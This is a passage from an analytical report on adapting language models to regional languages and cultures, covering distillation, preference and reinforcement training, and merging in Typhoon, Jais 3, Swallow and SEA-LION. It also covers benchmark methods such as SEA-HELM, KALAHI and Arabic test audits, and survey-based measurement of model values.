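The best evidence on how much local data is needed for distillation comes from Thailand. In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) trained a small Qwen3 base model with fine-tuning alone or with fine-tuning followed by distillation. They tried both methods with and without 40,000 Thai examples added to a much larger set of English data. A mixed-language test checked whether the model could write Thai with the occasional English words that Thai speakers use.

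| Training | Thai conversation (out of 10) | Thai instruction following | Mixed Thai and English | Thai exams and regional knowledge | Average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no Thai data | 4.36 | 57.44 | 34.4 | 62.13 | 33.07 |
| Fine-tuning, with Thai data | 5.67 | 73.35 | 65.4 | 61.28 | 37.45 |
| Fine-tuning and distillation, no Thai data | 6.28 | 72.62 | 80.8 | 59.32 | 42.02 |
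| Fine-tuning and distillation, with Thai data | 6.44 | 75.98 | 93.4 | 61.19 | 43.94 |

The model that went through distillation without Thai examples conversed better in Thai than the one fine-tuned on Thai examples alone. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai conclude that distillation transfers much of the teacher's general way of interacting, and that Thai data then refines the language. Distillation did little to improve the model's knowledge of Thailand.

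The comparison is closely but not exactly matched. Removing the Thai examples also made the training set smaller, and the distilled models got a round of training that the fine-tuned models did not. The result presumably depends on a teacher that writes good Thai, so it may not hold for NVIDIA's model in Burmese.

The student scored 93.4 on the mixed-language test when the teacher supplied probabilities for its entire vocabulary, but only 69.8 when the teacher supplied just its top candidates. The overall average fell by just over a point. The researchers suspect that the shorter list omits rare but natural choices, such as transliterated words. SEA-LION-v4.8 also uses only the teacher's top candidates, so it may have lost some of these choices. But the Thai project used forward KL, and used the student's own text in only a quarter of the training steps, so the size of any loss in SEA-LION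 could be quite different.

### A preference stage against repetition

Jais 3 uses its preference stage only to stop the model from repeating itself. Models that reason at length sometimes repeat a passage until they reach their output limit, since each repetition makes the next more likely. *Jais 3* reports that supervised fine-tuning had made the problem worse, raising the average loop rate across the six models from 8.2 to 13.8 per cent.

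The team ran each fine-tuned model on public prompts, then used a program to find text in the answers that repeated at least four times in a row. In each training example, the rejected item is the single token that starts the first repetition. The preferred items are other tokens that the model had ranked as plausible at that point.

Each model trained on about 11,000 examples. The loss raises the preferred tokens' scores until they exceed the rejected token's score by a set margin. A second term keeps the other tokens' scores close to their earlier values.

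The average loop rate fell to 1.2 per cent. It fell from 31.1 to 1.2 per cent for the smallest model and from 5.4 to 1.9 per cent for the largest. The stage also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average Arabic score by about two points, because a model stuck in a loop never finishes its answer. Arabic users would see different loop rates, because the test used mostly English collections of mathematics, code and chat, with settings that make loops more common.

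This stage uses a method from preference training to fix a technical fault. No person compared any answers for it, so the training signal contains no Arab judgement about what a good answer says.

### Rewards for Arabic grammar

The last stage of Jais 3 is reinforcement learning on 19,769 training entries with answers that a program can check. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the program gives each one a reward R. The training signal for a response is its advantage, the difference between its reward and the group's average:

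Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R₁₆) / 16

If four of the 16 responses solve a mathematics problem and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct responses have an advantage of 0.75, so training makes them more probable. The others have an advantage of −0.25 and become less probable. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

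About a third of the entries are exercises in formal Arabic. In *i'rab*, the traditional analysis of sentences, the model has to name each word's grammatical role and case. In *tashkeel*, it adds the vowel marks that most Arabic writing omits. The program scores *tashkeel* by combining the shares of correct letters, correct words and correct word endings, which often show grammatical case. It gives no credit if the model has changed any of the original letters.

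The reference answers come from the Qur'an, classical works, and school examination keys from several Arab countries. Arab scholars and examiners therefore directly influence what the model learns, but only about the rules of formal Arabic, since the exercises do not cover dialect grammar.

The largest group of entries tests instruction following. Many combine a request about food, religion, finance or the United Arab Emirates with a formal requirement, such as using the dual form of a given word. The program checks the requirement and penalizes faults such as repetition or the wrong script, so a model can earn the full reward even if it gets an Emirati recipe wrong.

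Unlike most of these projects, *Jais 3* reports results from immediately before and after this stage. Arabic instruction following rose by 7.0 points on average, and scores for grammar and vowel marks rose by 5.4 to 9.1 points. In mathematics and code, the smallest model gained 23.4 points, while the largest gained only 0.7 because it was already near the top of the scale. The largest model's score on the team's own test of Arabic instruction following rose from 83.7 to 94–95 per cent, but this probably overstates the general improvement because the test and the training used the same checking programs.

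The 3.7-billion-parameter model's *i'rab* (grammar) score rose from 64.6 to 74.8 when it reasoned at length, but only from 64.1 to 64.5 in the mode with less reasoning.

The team also trained this model on one skill at a time, with the same total amount of training for each skill. Its grammar improved about as much as with mixed training, but its scores on short mathematics problems ended 6 to 11 points below where they started, while mixed training preserved or improved them. The team ran each version only once, so the result is a reason for caution about training local skills in separate stages, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

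Reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do. In all but the smallest model, the success rate on a single attempt rose more than the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai also wanted to add knowledge, so at randomly chosen steps they combined reinforcement learning with ordinary next-token training on text from the relevant field. They report that this improved Thai legal reasoning and knowledge of Thailand.

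### Mathematics rewards for Swallow

Training for the gpt-oss versions of Swallow also ends with reinforcement learning, but only on mathematics. The problems came from a collection by the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

Swallow LLM reports that the 20-billion-parameter model scores 23.3 points above gpt-oss on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the 120-billion-parameter model scores 15.0 points above. The larger model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 8.6 points in English. The team does not know why, but suggests that its test settings may have contributed.

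These figures reflect the whole adaptation, not just reinforcement learning. Part of the mathematics gain may come from longer reasoning, since the team ran gpt-oss at its medium setting. The versions from before reinforcement learning are public, so other researchers could measure its effect directly.

The fine-tuning data also came from a foreign teacher model. According to Swallow LLM, gpt-oss-120b generated the responses and reasoning in all 1.1 million examples, about 300,000 of which were Japanese conversations. The larger Swallow model was therefore trained to reproduce answers from the model it was built from, which is unlikely to have given it different values. The developers say they have not tuned the models to match human intent or safety considerations.

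### What merging keeps and loses

Merging combines the parameters of existing models without further training. Models with the same architecture have parameters in matching positions, so a program can combine them one by one. A simple method starts from a common ancestor θ₀ and adds a weighted share of each descendant's changes:

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

If local training moves a parameter from 0.20 to 0.30, averaging the model equally with its ancestor brings the parameter back to 0.25, which undoes half the change. The model's behaviour won't necessarily move halfway back, because each answer depends on many parameters acting together. Developers have to test a merged model to see which effects of local training remain.

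Ng and colleagues merged the Llama version of SEA-LION 3 three times, mainly to recover skills it had lost. They first combined versions of the model from different training stages. They then added Meta's original chat model, an older SEA-LION model and another developer's version of Llama. After preference training, they merged the versions from before and after that stage with Meta's chat model.

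| Version | Tamil language tasks | Indonesian conversation | Thai conversation | English instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original chat model | 15.40 | 56.38 | 54.34 | 77.03 |
| After first merge | 46.63 | 57.04 | 50.28 | 76.16 |
| After second merge | 35.40 | 56.38 | 58.86 | 82.61 |
| After preference training | 26.40 | 68.20 | 64.92 | 75.76 |
| After final merge | 43.61 | 62.65 | 65.13 | 80.35 |

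The second merge improved Thai conversation and English instruction following but lowered the score in Tamil, the weakest language for Meta's model, by 11 points. Dilution of the local training would explain that drop, but not why the final merge scored higher in Tamil than any of the three models that went into it. Merging can evidently restore an ability that preference training had suppressed.

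The final merge also undid almost half of the improvement in Indonesian conversation from preference training. In the Gemma version, it removed all of the Indonesian gain and about half of the Thai gain, but kept nearly all of the Vietnamese gain. Despite these losses, the overall average barely changed, from 69.37 to 69.35.

AI Singapore merged both sizes of SEA-LION-v4.8 with NVIDIA models after distillation. The larger one had been adapted from Nemotron 3 Super and was merged with that same model, so the merge probably moved many parameters part of the way back toward their original values. The smaller one was merged with a chat model that NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B* describes as intended for English and programming languages, with support for Japanese and four European languages. AI Singapore published scores only for the merged models, so the effect of merging on their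 local abilities is unknown.

### Whose judgement reaches the model

Local teams still make important decisions when they use these methods. AI Singapore chose the languages, prompts and teacher, and the Jais team chose to reward vowel marks. But for questions without a checkable answer, SEA-LION's training signal comes mainly from NVIDIA's model and the responses in SEA-Instruct. A team could first train the teacher on the choices of Thai or Indonesian annotators, but none of these projects describes doing so.

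Distillation may pass on values as well as conversational style, but this is an inference. The Thai experiment makes it plausible, because the student picked up much of the teacher's way of answering without any Thai examples. However, the experiment tested conversation and accuracy, not values, and a student could learn to write like its teacher without expressing the same opinions about religion or family. None of the projects has published a test of values before and after distillation, reinforcement learning or merging.

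Rewards for grammar and mathematics seem less likely to change a model's opinions, but they could do so indirectly. During reinforcement learning, the Jais 3 models assigned higher probability to the tokens they produced, so their responses became less varied. If this extends to contested questions, a model that used to give several answers might settle on one, even though no reward favoured it.

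Researchers could test this now for Jais 3, because its developers released the model from every training stage. They could ask the versions from before and after reinforcement learning the same survey questions and compare the range of answers. The test would be less clean for SEA-LION-v4.8, because AI Singapore released only the models from before post-training and after the final merge. Any change in answers between the two could come from fine-tuning, NVIDIA's teacher model or NVIDIA's parameters.

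## Language skill and cultural knowledge after adaptation

Adaptation can improve a model's command of a language without adding much knowledge of its speakers' culture. In tests of finished models, the largest gains are in languages the base model handled badly. Gains in cultural knowledge are less consistent, and strong general models sometimes equal or beat the regional ones. Nearly all these comparisons measure the effect of a team's whole training pipeline, so readers have to infer how much local instructions or preference pairs contributed.

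### How SEA-HELM turns answers into scores

AI Singapore tests its models with SEA-HELM, its own collection of tasks in Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version that covers Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese. The tasks test reading comprehension, translation, reasoning, instruction following, conversation, grammar, culture and safety.

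Susanto and colleagues preferred texts by native speakers because translations tend to keep traces of the original language, but they often had to use translations. In the first version, most of the Indonesian reading and reasoning tasks come from Indonesian sources. The Thai reading questions are human translations from English, and one Tamil reasoning test is a machine translation. In every language, the tests of instruction following and conversation are adapted from English ones.

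Native speakers adapted the content of the instruction-following test as well as its wording. They removed prompts about capital letters, which Thai and Tamil do not have, and replaced requirements about letter frequency with requirements about numbers. A program scores each model by multiplying its accuracy by the share of its answers in the right language. On the Thai test, a model that meets 80 per cent of the requirements but writes only half its answers in Thai scores 40.

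In many other tasks, the prompt instructs the model to put a label before its answer, such as *Jawaban*, Indonesian for "answer". If the label is missing, the scoring program treats the answer as blank. A model can therefore lose points for not following this instruction even when its answer is correct.

SEA-HELM rescales scores so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. On a test with four options per question, guessing is right 25 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent correct becomes 100 × (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60. It averages the task scores for each ability, then the ability scores for each language, then the language scores, so Burmese counts as much as Indonesian in the overall score.

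The first version ran each model once, with settings that always select the most probable token. For SEA-LION-v4.8, AI Singapore ran each model eight times with its default settings and averaged the results for each prompt. It also estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of prompts at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculating the score on that set. This was repeated 2,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the confidence interval.

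The interval accounts for variation from the choice of prompts, but not for variation between training runs on the same data. AI Singapore reports its scores by language without intervals, so differences of a point or less mean little. Eight of the SEA-HELM paper's ten authors also contributed to SEA-LION-v4.8, so largely the same team decided what to train and what to measure.

### KALAHI and SEA-NLI

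KALAHI tests whether a model can respond suitably to situations that Filipinos face in daily life. Its developers wrote the 150 prompts with native Filipino speakers. In the original task, the model chooses from several responses. AI Singapore has added a version in which the model writes its own response and a judge model grades it against criteria made for that prompt.

The open version is closer to ordinary use because the model has to produce the answer itself. If the question about patting a Thai host's child came with four options, a model could answer correctly by recognizing the warning among them.

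Susanto and colleagues contrast KALAHI with tests based on large opinion surveys, which they call "top-down" because people outside a community often choose the questions. KALAHI tests more than cultural knowledge, since a suitable response can depend on what Filipinos value as well as on facts about the Philippines.

SEA-NLI provides most of the evidence on culture in the other languages. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SEA-NLI uses this format in the native language to test knowledge of how cultural things are related. An item might pair a sentence about a festival with a claim about the food people eat there. A correct answer requires language skill, reasoning and knowledge of the custom, so a low score in Burmese could reflect a weakness in any of the three.

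### SEA-LION-v4.8 and the NVIDIA models

At 120 billion parameters, adaptation raised the overall SEA-HELM score from 49.30 to 63.44. At 30 billion, the adapted model scored about 5 points higher than both NVIDIA baselines, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

| SEA-HELM score | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | SEA-LION-v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | SEA-LION-v4.8, 120B |
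|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 3.79 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 58.69 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 64.34 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 58.76 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 17.23 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 58.66 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 60.97 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Overall | 46.89 | 46.06 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |

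Tamil and Burmese account for about three fifths of the gain at 120 billion parameters. The gain in Indonesian, which NVIDIA's model already handled well, was only 2.3 points. AI Singapore describes improvements in all seven languages at both sizes, but the smaller model's Thai score is slightly below Nano's.

The Burmese gain at 30 billion parameters came almost entirely from instruction following, which rose from 15.47 to 53.13, and text generation, which rose from 7.17 to 18.97. The adapted model still scored 0 on Burmese culture and language understanding, and less than 2 on knowledge and reasoning. It had learned to produce Burmese in a requested form, but on questions with a right answer it either did no better than guessing or failed to mark its answers as the test requires. The larger model did improve on these questions, from 2.25 to 43.46 in understanding and from 0 to 34.60 in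 knowledge.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. A language's score should be the average of its scores for separate abilities, and Nano's eight Thai ability scores do average 62.90. The same calculation gives 58.66 for Nemotron 3 Super and 62.60 for the larger SEA-LION model, but their published scores are 56.61 and 68.66. Using the calculated averages would reduce the Thai gain from 12 points to 4 and the Vietnamese gain from 15 points to 4.

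The recalculated Thai averages exactly match the scores published for two of the 30-billion-parameter models, so AI Singapore may have mixed up some rows, but it is unclear which set of scores contains the error. If the averages are recalculated wherever the ability scores allow it, the overall gain at 120 billion parameters would still be about 12 points, and the large gains in Tamil and Burmese would remain.

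### Cultural scores at the two sizes

The cultural scores follow a different pattern from the language scores. They come from the ability scores, whose rows may be mixed up, so the same problem may affect them.

| Cultural score | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | SEA-LION-v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | SEA-LION-v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 37.68 |
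| Filipino | 52.23 | 64.29 | 65.38 | 53.07 | 71.72 |
| Indonesian | 56.10 | 55.34 | 58.29 | 48.82 | 67.85 |
| Malay | 31.86 | 30.77 | 45.42 | 41.47 | 54.88 |
| Tamil | 10.16 | 0.00 | 3.27 | 18.81 | 47.47 |
| Thai | 50.71 | 65.56 | 48.98 | 50.18 | 61.99 |
| Vietnamese | 39.48 | 62.76 | 50.31 | 35.49 | 50.84 |

In Thai, the smaller SEA-LION model scores 1.7 points below Nano and 16.6 below Lightning, while the larger one scores 11.8 above its counterpart. Lightning has the highest Thai and Vietnamese cultural scores of the five models, but merging it into the smaller SEA-LION model evidently did not transfer that ability.

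The Tamil results show most clearly that a model can improve at a language without gaining cultural knowledge. Adaptation raised the smaller model's language understanding score, which covers ordinary Tamil reading tasks, from 19.38 to 75.26, while its score on questions about Tamil culture fell from 10.16 to 3.27.

Averaged over the seven languages, the cultural score rose by 4.4 points for the 30-billion-parameter model and by 20.7 points for the 120-billion-parameter model. The amount of continued pretraining does not explain this difference. Takase and Honda measured computation for Japanese as parameters multiplied by training tokens, and by that measure the larger model's continued pretraining took about 11 per cent less computation than the smaller one's. The measure is only a rough guide here, because both SEA-LION models activate a tenth of their parameters for each token, and Takase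 and Honda did not study such models.

The larger base model may already have known things about the region that it could not express in Burmese or Tamil until adaptation improved its command of those languages. It may also have learned more from the same teacher during distillation. AI Singapore's published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Repairing the Arabic tests

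Before comparing Jais 3 with other models, its developers removed faulty questions from 15 existing test sets. Many Arabic leaderboards score multiple-choice questions by the probability that a model assigns to each option. The Jais team instead had every model write its answers freely and used other models to grade most of the answers.

For each set, the team collected every question that at least one of several strong models got wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then separately checked each question, its options and the official answer. The team removed a question only if all three models found a fault serious enough to prevent reliable scoring.

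This process removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3 per cent. The share ranged from 0.6 per cent of one small culture test to 18.2 per cent of MedAraBench, a medical test. In about half the removed questions, at least two of the models flagged the official answer as wrong. The official answer to one question, for example, was that NATO has 15 members, although it has 32.

Translation caused some faults in the test. One arithmetic problem asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The official answer, 130, assumes the 26 letters of the English alphabet. An Arabic reader would assume the 28 letters of the Arabic alphabet and answer 140, and a model that did the same would have been marked wrong.

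According to *Jais 3*, the audit raised MedAraBench scores by 9.26 points on average and left the ranking of models essentially unchanged. Stronger models gained more, and the procedure favours them to some extent because the team looked for faults only among questions that strong models had missed. Two of the three judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, are also among the models compared, so a mistake shared by all three judges could remove a sound question that those two models get wrong. Arabic speakers reviewed a random sample of the removed questions.

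Faults are harder to define in questions about customs. The audit removed 73 questions from ArabCulture, a test of everyday customs in 13 countries, most often because they were ambiguous. One question had three equally plausible options, but only one was marked correct. Such a question may be badly written, or the custom may vary from place to place.

### Jais 3 against general models

Jais 3 scores 9 to 35 points higher on average in Arabic than the K2 Horizon models it came from, which already had some ability in the language. These gains reflect the entire adaptation, from continued pretraining to reinforcement learning.

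Each cell in the table below gives the score of a Jais 3 model, followed by the best score by another developer's open-weight model in the same size class. ArabicMMLU consists of school and university exam questions, and Alyah tests knowledge of Emirati culture, heritage and dialect. IFEval-Ar and AraIFBench test instruction following.

| Jais 3 model | ArabicMMLU | ArabCulture | Alyah | IFEval-Ar | AraIFBench |
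|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 70.4 / 63.1 | 74.0 / 68.6 | 73.8 / 68.1 | 71.3 / 62.6 | 91.1 / 33.1 |
| 3.7B | 83.3 / 75.2 | 84.3 / 76.2 | 79.7 / 69.7 | 79.0 / 73.0 | 92.6 / 53.7 |
| 7B | 85.2 / 84.1 | 84.9 / 87.0 | 80.7 / 82.5 | 80.2 / 78.7 | 91.6 / 75.3 |
| 32B | 88.6 / 89.5 | 88.2 / 91.4 | 83.0 / 88.4 | 80.0 / 79.5 | 88.7 / 84.2 |
| 375B | 89.3 / 89.3 | 89.8 / 89.8 | 87.6 / 82.4 | 77.7 / 79.2 | 93.9 / 81.7 |

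The two smallest models lead on all ten tests of Islamic knowledge, Arab culture and Arabic language. Small general models have little capacity for any one language, so a developer can gain a lot by concentrating on Arabic, but this advantage shrinks as general models get larger.

At the 32-billion-parameter scale, Google's Gemma 4 31B leads six of the ten tests, including those on Arab customs, Emirati heritage, cuisine and grammar. Jais 3 models lead three, all on Islamic knowledge, and the older Jais 2 70B leads the remaining test, on interpreting poetry. The largest Jais 3 model has about twelve times as many parameters as Gemma but scores slightly lower on Emirati culture, with 87.56 compared with Gemma's 88.43.

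Gemma 4 also wrote the questions and answers in Jais 3's country-knowledge data, so it would not be surprising if a Jais model of similar size came close to Gemma without passing it. When Gemma 4 31B judged translation between English, formal Arabic and the dialects, it gave its own translations 92.79 and those of Jais 3 32B 91.54. That difference is too small to trust when the judge is scoring its own translations.

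The best closed models do better still. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than the largest Jais 3 model on nine of the ten tests, leading by 5.8 points on ArabCulture and 14.1 on poetry. Jais led by 10 points on the tenth, which involves checking statements against the Qur'an and hadith. On this evidence, a government that cared only about knowledge of Arab culture would do better to buy access to a foreign model.

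A model's lead in instruction following can depend heavily on the test. The Jais team's AraIFBench combines real Arabic requests with requirements that a program can check. For example, a model must use exactly 12 words and exactly three Arabic commas to answer whether AI will endanger humans. The smallest Jais 3 model leads its class by 58 points on AraIFBench but by less than 9 on IFEval-Ar, an adaptation of an English test. The team screened the training prompts against AraIFBench, but Jais 3 was still trained on similar tasks, which may have been rare in its rivals' training data.

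Knowledge scores can also reflect how often a model declines to answer. SimpleQA-Verified contains 1,000 short factual questions. When the largest Jais 3 model reasoned at length on the English version, it declined to answer 93.5 per cent of the questions it did not get right. When it reasoned less, that share fell to 0.6 per cent, and its main score rose from 5.5 to 13.4 because it attempted more questions. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the gap does not come from a difference in stored knowledge.

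### Exam questions and native speakers in six countries

The most direct outside test of sovereign models is now two years old. Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University tested ten models released between April and November 2024 on 787 multiple-choice questions about six countries, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. They ran each model five times and averaged the results.

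Several regional models did no better than foreign models on questions about their own region. Typhoon, the Thai model derived from Llama 3 8B, answered 45.82 per cent of the Thai questions correctly, compared with 47.14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The gap is three questions out of 227, so the adaptation probably made no difference to this kind of knowledge. Fifty of the Thai questions covered subjects such as mathematics and science, but leaving them out did not put Typhoon ahead.

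The Nordic model from AI Sweden, also based on Llama 3, answered 61.39 per cent of the Norwegian questions correctly, one question fewer than Llama. Typhoon got the same score as the Nordic model.

HyperClovaX, from the South Korean company Naver, scored 71.72 per cent on questions about Korea, compared with 87.59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It scored 14 to 16 points higher than two large models from France and China, Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B.

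Across all ten models, average accuracy was 77.33 per cent on home-country questions and 64.95 per cent on questions about other countries. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). The comparison is also weak because the questions varied in difficulty from country to country, and because the home results include GPT-4o and Llama on questions about the United States, where even the lowest-scoring model got 83 per cent.

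Fifteen native speakers then rated longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The answers either gave advice on five cultural situations per country or continued a well-known novel. Each country had only two or three raters, and their agreement on the advice was modest, with a linear weighted kappa of 0.31 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The Thai ratings also show a difference between language skill and cultural knowledge. On the advice questions, Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency, while Llama 3 scored only 1.0. For fit with Thai norms, Typhoon scored 3.0 and Llama 3 scored 3.5. That half-point difference means little with two raters, but the ratings give no evidence that more fluent Thai brought better cultural advice.

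Korean raters scored the Korean model HyperClovaX 4.3 for the cultural fit of its advice and GPT-4o 4.8. In the story task, which required more than facts about Korea, they rated HyperClovaX higher, at 4.7 to GPT-4o's 4.3. Exaone, another Korean model, told a visitor that wedding guests should wear traditional dress, though guests rarely do.

These results should not be taken to represent all regional models. Chae and colleagues added a newer 32-billion-parameter version of Exaone, released in December 2024, which scored 75.19 per cent in Korean, above HyperClovaX. The 2026 results are better for regional models in some ways. The larger SEA-LION model gained almost 12 points over its counterpart on Thai culture, whereas Typhoon had gained nothing on Thai exams. But the smaller SEA-LION model did not improve on Thai culture, and the best foreign models still lead on Arab culture, as GPT-4o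 did on Korean exams. The questions and countries differ too much to measure how far the gap has narrowed.

### An outside test of Swallow

In an independent comparison, Takase and Honda tested an 8-billion-parameter Japanese model, Swallow, against Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model of the same size. Swallow scored higher on NIILC, a set of questions that require knowledge of Japan, and on two other tests of that kind.

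| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Swallow 8B |
|---|---|---|
| JAQKET, Japanese quiz questions | 27.5 | 65.5 |
| Exam questions on Japanese culture | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics, in Japanese | 53.2 | 60.0 |
| Mathematics, in English | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| General exam questions, in Japanese | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| General exam questions, in English | 43.5 | 43.0 |

This is stronger evidence of local knowledge than the Thai results for Typhoon. The quiz score more than doubled while the English scores barely fell. Adaptation can cause much larger losses. When the Japanese company ELYZA adapted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B chat model, the quiz score rose from 49.9 to 61.7, but mathematics scores fell from 87.2 to 61.6 in English and from 76.0 to 69.2 in Japanese.

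However, the Swallow result is poor evidence for the value of local alignment data, because the Swallow team, like Takase and Honda, found that knowledge of Japan was linked mainly to continued pretraining.

### Clues to the effect of local alignment data

In the SEA-LION results, Filipino offers the best clue to where the cultural gains came from, because it had its own data only in post-training. The larger model's cultural score in Filipino rose by 18.7 points, more than in Malay, Thai or Vietnamese and about as much as in Indonesian. AI Singapore merged this model only with its NVIDIA counterpart, which scored 53.07 in Filipino, so the merge is unlikely to have supplied the knowledge.

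Post-training may therefore have added to the model's knowledge of Filipino culture, or improved its use of knowledge it already had. But the teacher model and transfer from related languages could also have contributed. The Filipino score includes KALAHI, where a judge model grades written answers, so better style could account for some of the increase.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 scored 88.76 for converting Egyptian Arabic between Arabic and Latin script, compared with 76.99 for the newer Jais 3 7B. Jais 3 7B nevertheless beats it by 29 points on exam questions in Arabic dialects. The 1.85 million Egyptian examples used to fine-tune Jais 2 may well have taught it the conversion skill, though the two models also differ in almost every other part of their training.

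The effect of poetry exercises is less clear. Jais 2 70B, whose fine-tuning data included exercises based on more than 400,000 poems, leads the open-weight models in interpreting Arabic poems. But the 8-billion-parameter Jais 2 scores 9 points below Jais 3 7B on the same test. If the exercises helped, they did not help enough to make up for a weaker model.

*Jais 3* reports scores from immediately before and after one stage of alignment, reinforcement learning. When the 3.7-billion-parameter model reasoned at length, this stage raised its instruction-following scores by 5.4 points in Arabic and 7.9 points in English. Most of what the model learned from Arabic exercises was therefore not specific to Arabic. ArabCulture and Alyah scores each rose by 0.9 points, within the margin of error. This is unsurprising because the rewards for the Arabic exercises depended on the form of the answer.

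This agrees with NVIDIA's controlled experiments in Hindi, where translated instructions improved conversation but left knowledge of India almost unchanged in a model already pretrained on Hindi. Neither project isolated the effect of examples written to teach local customs. SEA-LION's gain in Filipino is larger than those experiments would suggest, which is a reason to run that test.

Another team could run part of the test without any new training, because AI Singapore has released the SEA-LION models from just before post-training. The team could give these models the Filipino questions and compare their scores with those of the finished models. SEA-HELM normally gives base models five worked examples in the prompt and chat models none, so the team would have to use the same prompts for both.

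## Values and opinions after adaptation

A model can accurately describe what people in a country believe and still express different views in its own answers. For example, it might correctly report how most Jordanians view university education for girls, but argue from quite different assumptions when a Jordanian father asks for advice. Cultural tests so far have mostly measured knowledge. A government that wants a model to reflect national values also cares about the advice it gives, but there is much less evidence on how adaptation changes that advice.

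### Scoring a model with an opinion survey

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) uses 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, along with 1.53 million responses to the surveys from people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa.

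One question asks whether university is more important for a boy than for a girl, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The average answer in Jordan is 3.0. If m is the model's answer and h is the national average, the agreement score is

agreement = 1 − |m − h| / (highest option − lowest option)

The Jordanian average is 3, on a scale whose ends are three points apart. A model that answers 2 is one point away, so its distance is 1/3, or 0.33, and its agreement is 0.67. A model that answers 3 has an agreement of 1, the maximum.

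That perfect score can hide a poor match, because an average leaves out how much people disagree. Suppose that 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of Jordanians chose options 1 to 4. These invented shares also average 3.0. A model that always answers 3 matches the average but never gives the answers that 70 per cent of people gave. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares, captures this:

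½ (|0.1 − 0| + |0.2 − 0| + |0.3 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.7

The wording of the prompt also affects what a score measures. Zahraei and colleagues used three wordings, each in English and in the country's main language. The neutral wording doesn't mention a country, so the answers show the model's default opinions. For the persona wording, they told the model to imagine being, for instance, Jordanian. For the observer wording, they asked it how an average Jordanian would respond, which mainly tests its knowledge of Jordanians.

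### Arabic models and Arab opinion

Zahraei and colleagues tested 26 models, five of which they class as Arabic-specialized: Jais 2 8B, ALLaM, Fanar, and two sizes of Aya Expanse, although Aya Expanse is a multilingual family. For some of the models, the table gives the average distance between their answers and the national averages, so a lower number means the answers are closer to those averages.

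| Model | Neutral | Persona | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.283 | 0.241 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5 | 0.317 | 0.248 | 0.242 |
| Fanar | 0.302 | 0.276 | 0.265 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.314 | 0.292 | 0.266 |
| Jais 2 8B | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.442 | 0.437 | 0.440 |

The Arabic models were no closer to opinion in the region than general models of similar size, and usually further away. With the observer wording, Jais 2 was the furthest from regional opinion of all 23 models that had been through some alignment. Arabic isn't the main language in two of the 16 countries, Iran and Turkey, which may put the Arabic models at a slight disadvantage. The comparison can't show how Arabic training changed these models, because the study includes none of their unadapted counterparts.

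Prompting in the local language lowered agreement for nearly every model, including the Arabic-specialized ones. The average drop was 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average appears to weight each language equally, although Arabic is the language of 14 of the 16 countries. In Arabic, agreement fell by 0.016 with the persona wording and 0.033 with the observer wording. In Persian and Turkish, it fell by 0.036 to 0.092.

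Zahraei and colleagues do not attribute this drop to safety training. Most of the models are weaker in these languages, and the experiment can't separate a poorer grasp of the question from a poorer grasp of the culture. ALLaM and Fanar dropped less than models trained mainly on English, which fits either explanation.

The models also distinguished less between countries when prompted in Arabic. They gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 per cent of questions, compared with 46.5 per cent in English. Some identical answers are expected because a model picks a whole number, and several national averages may round to the same one. But the language of the prompt doesn't change Arab opinion, so the 20-point difference comes from the models.

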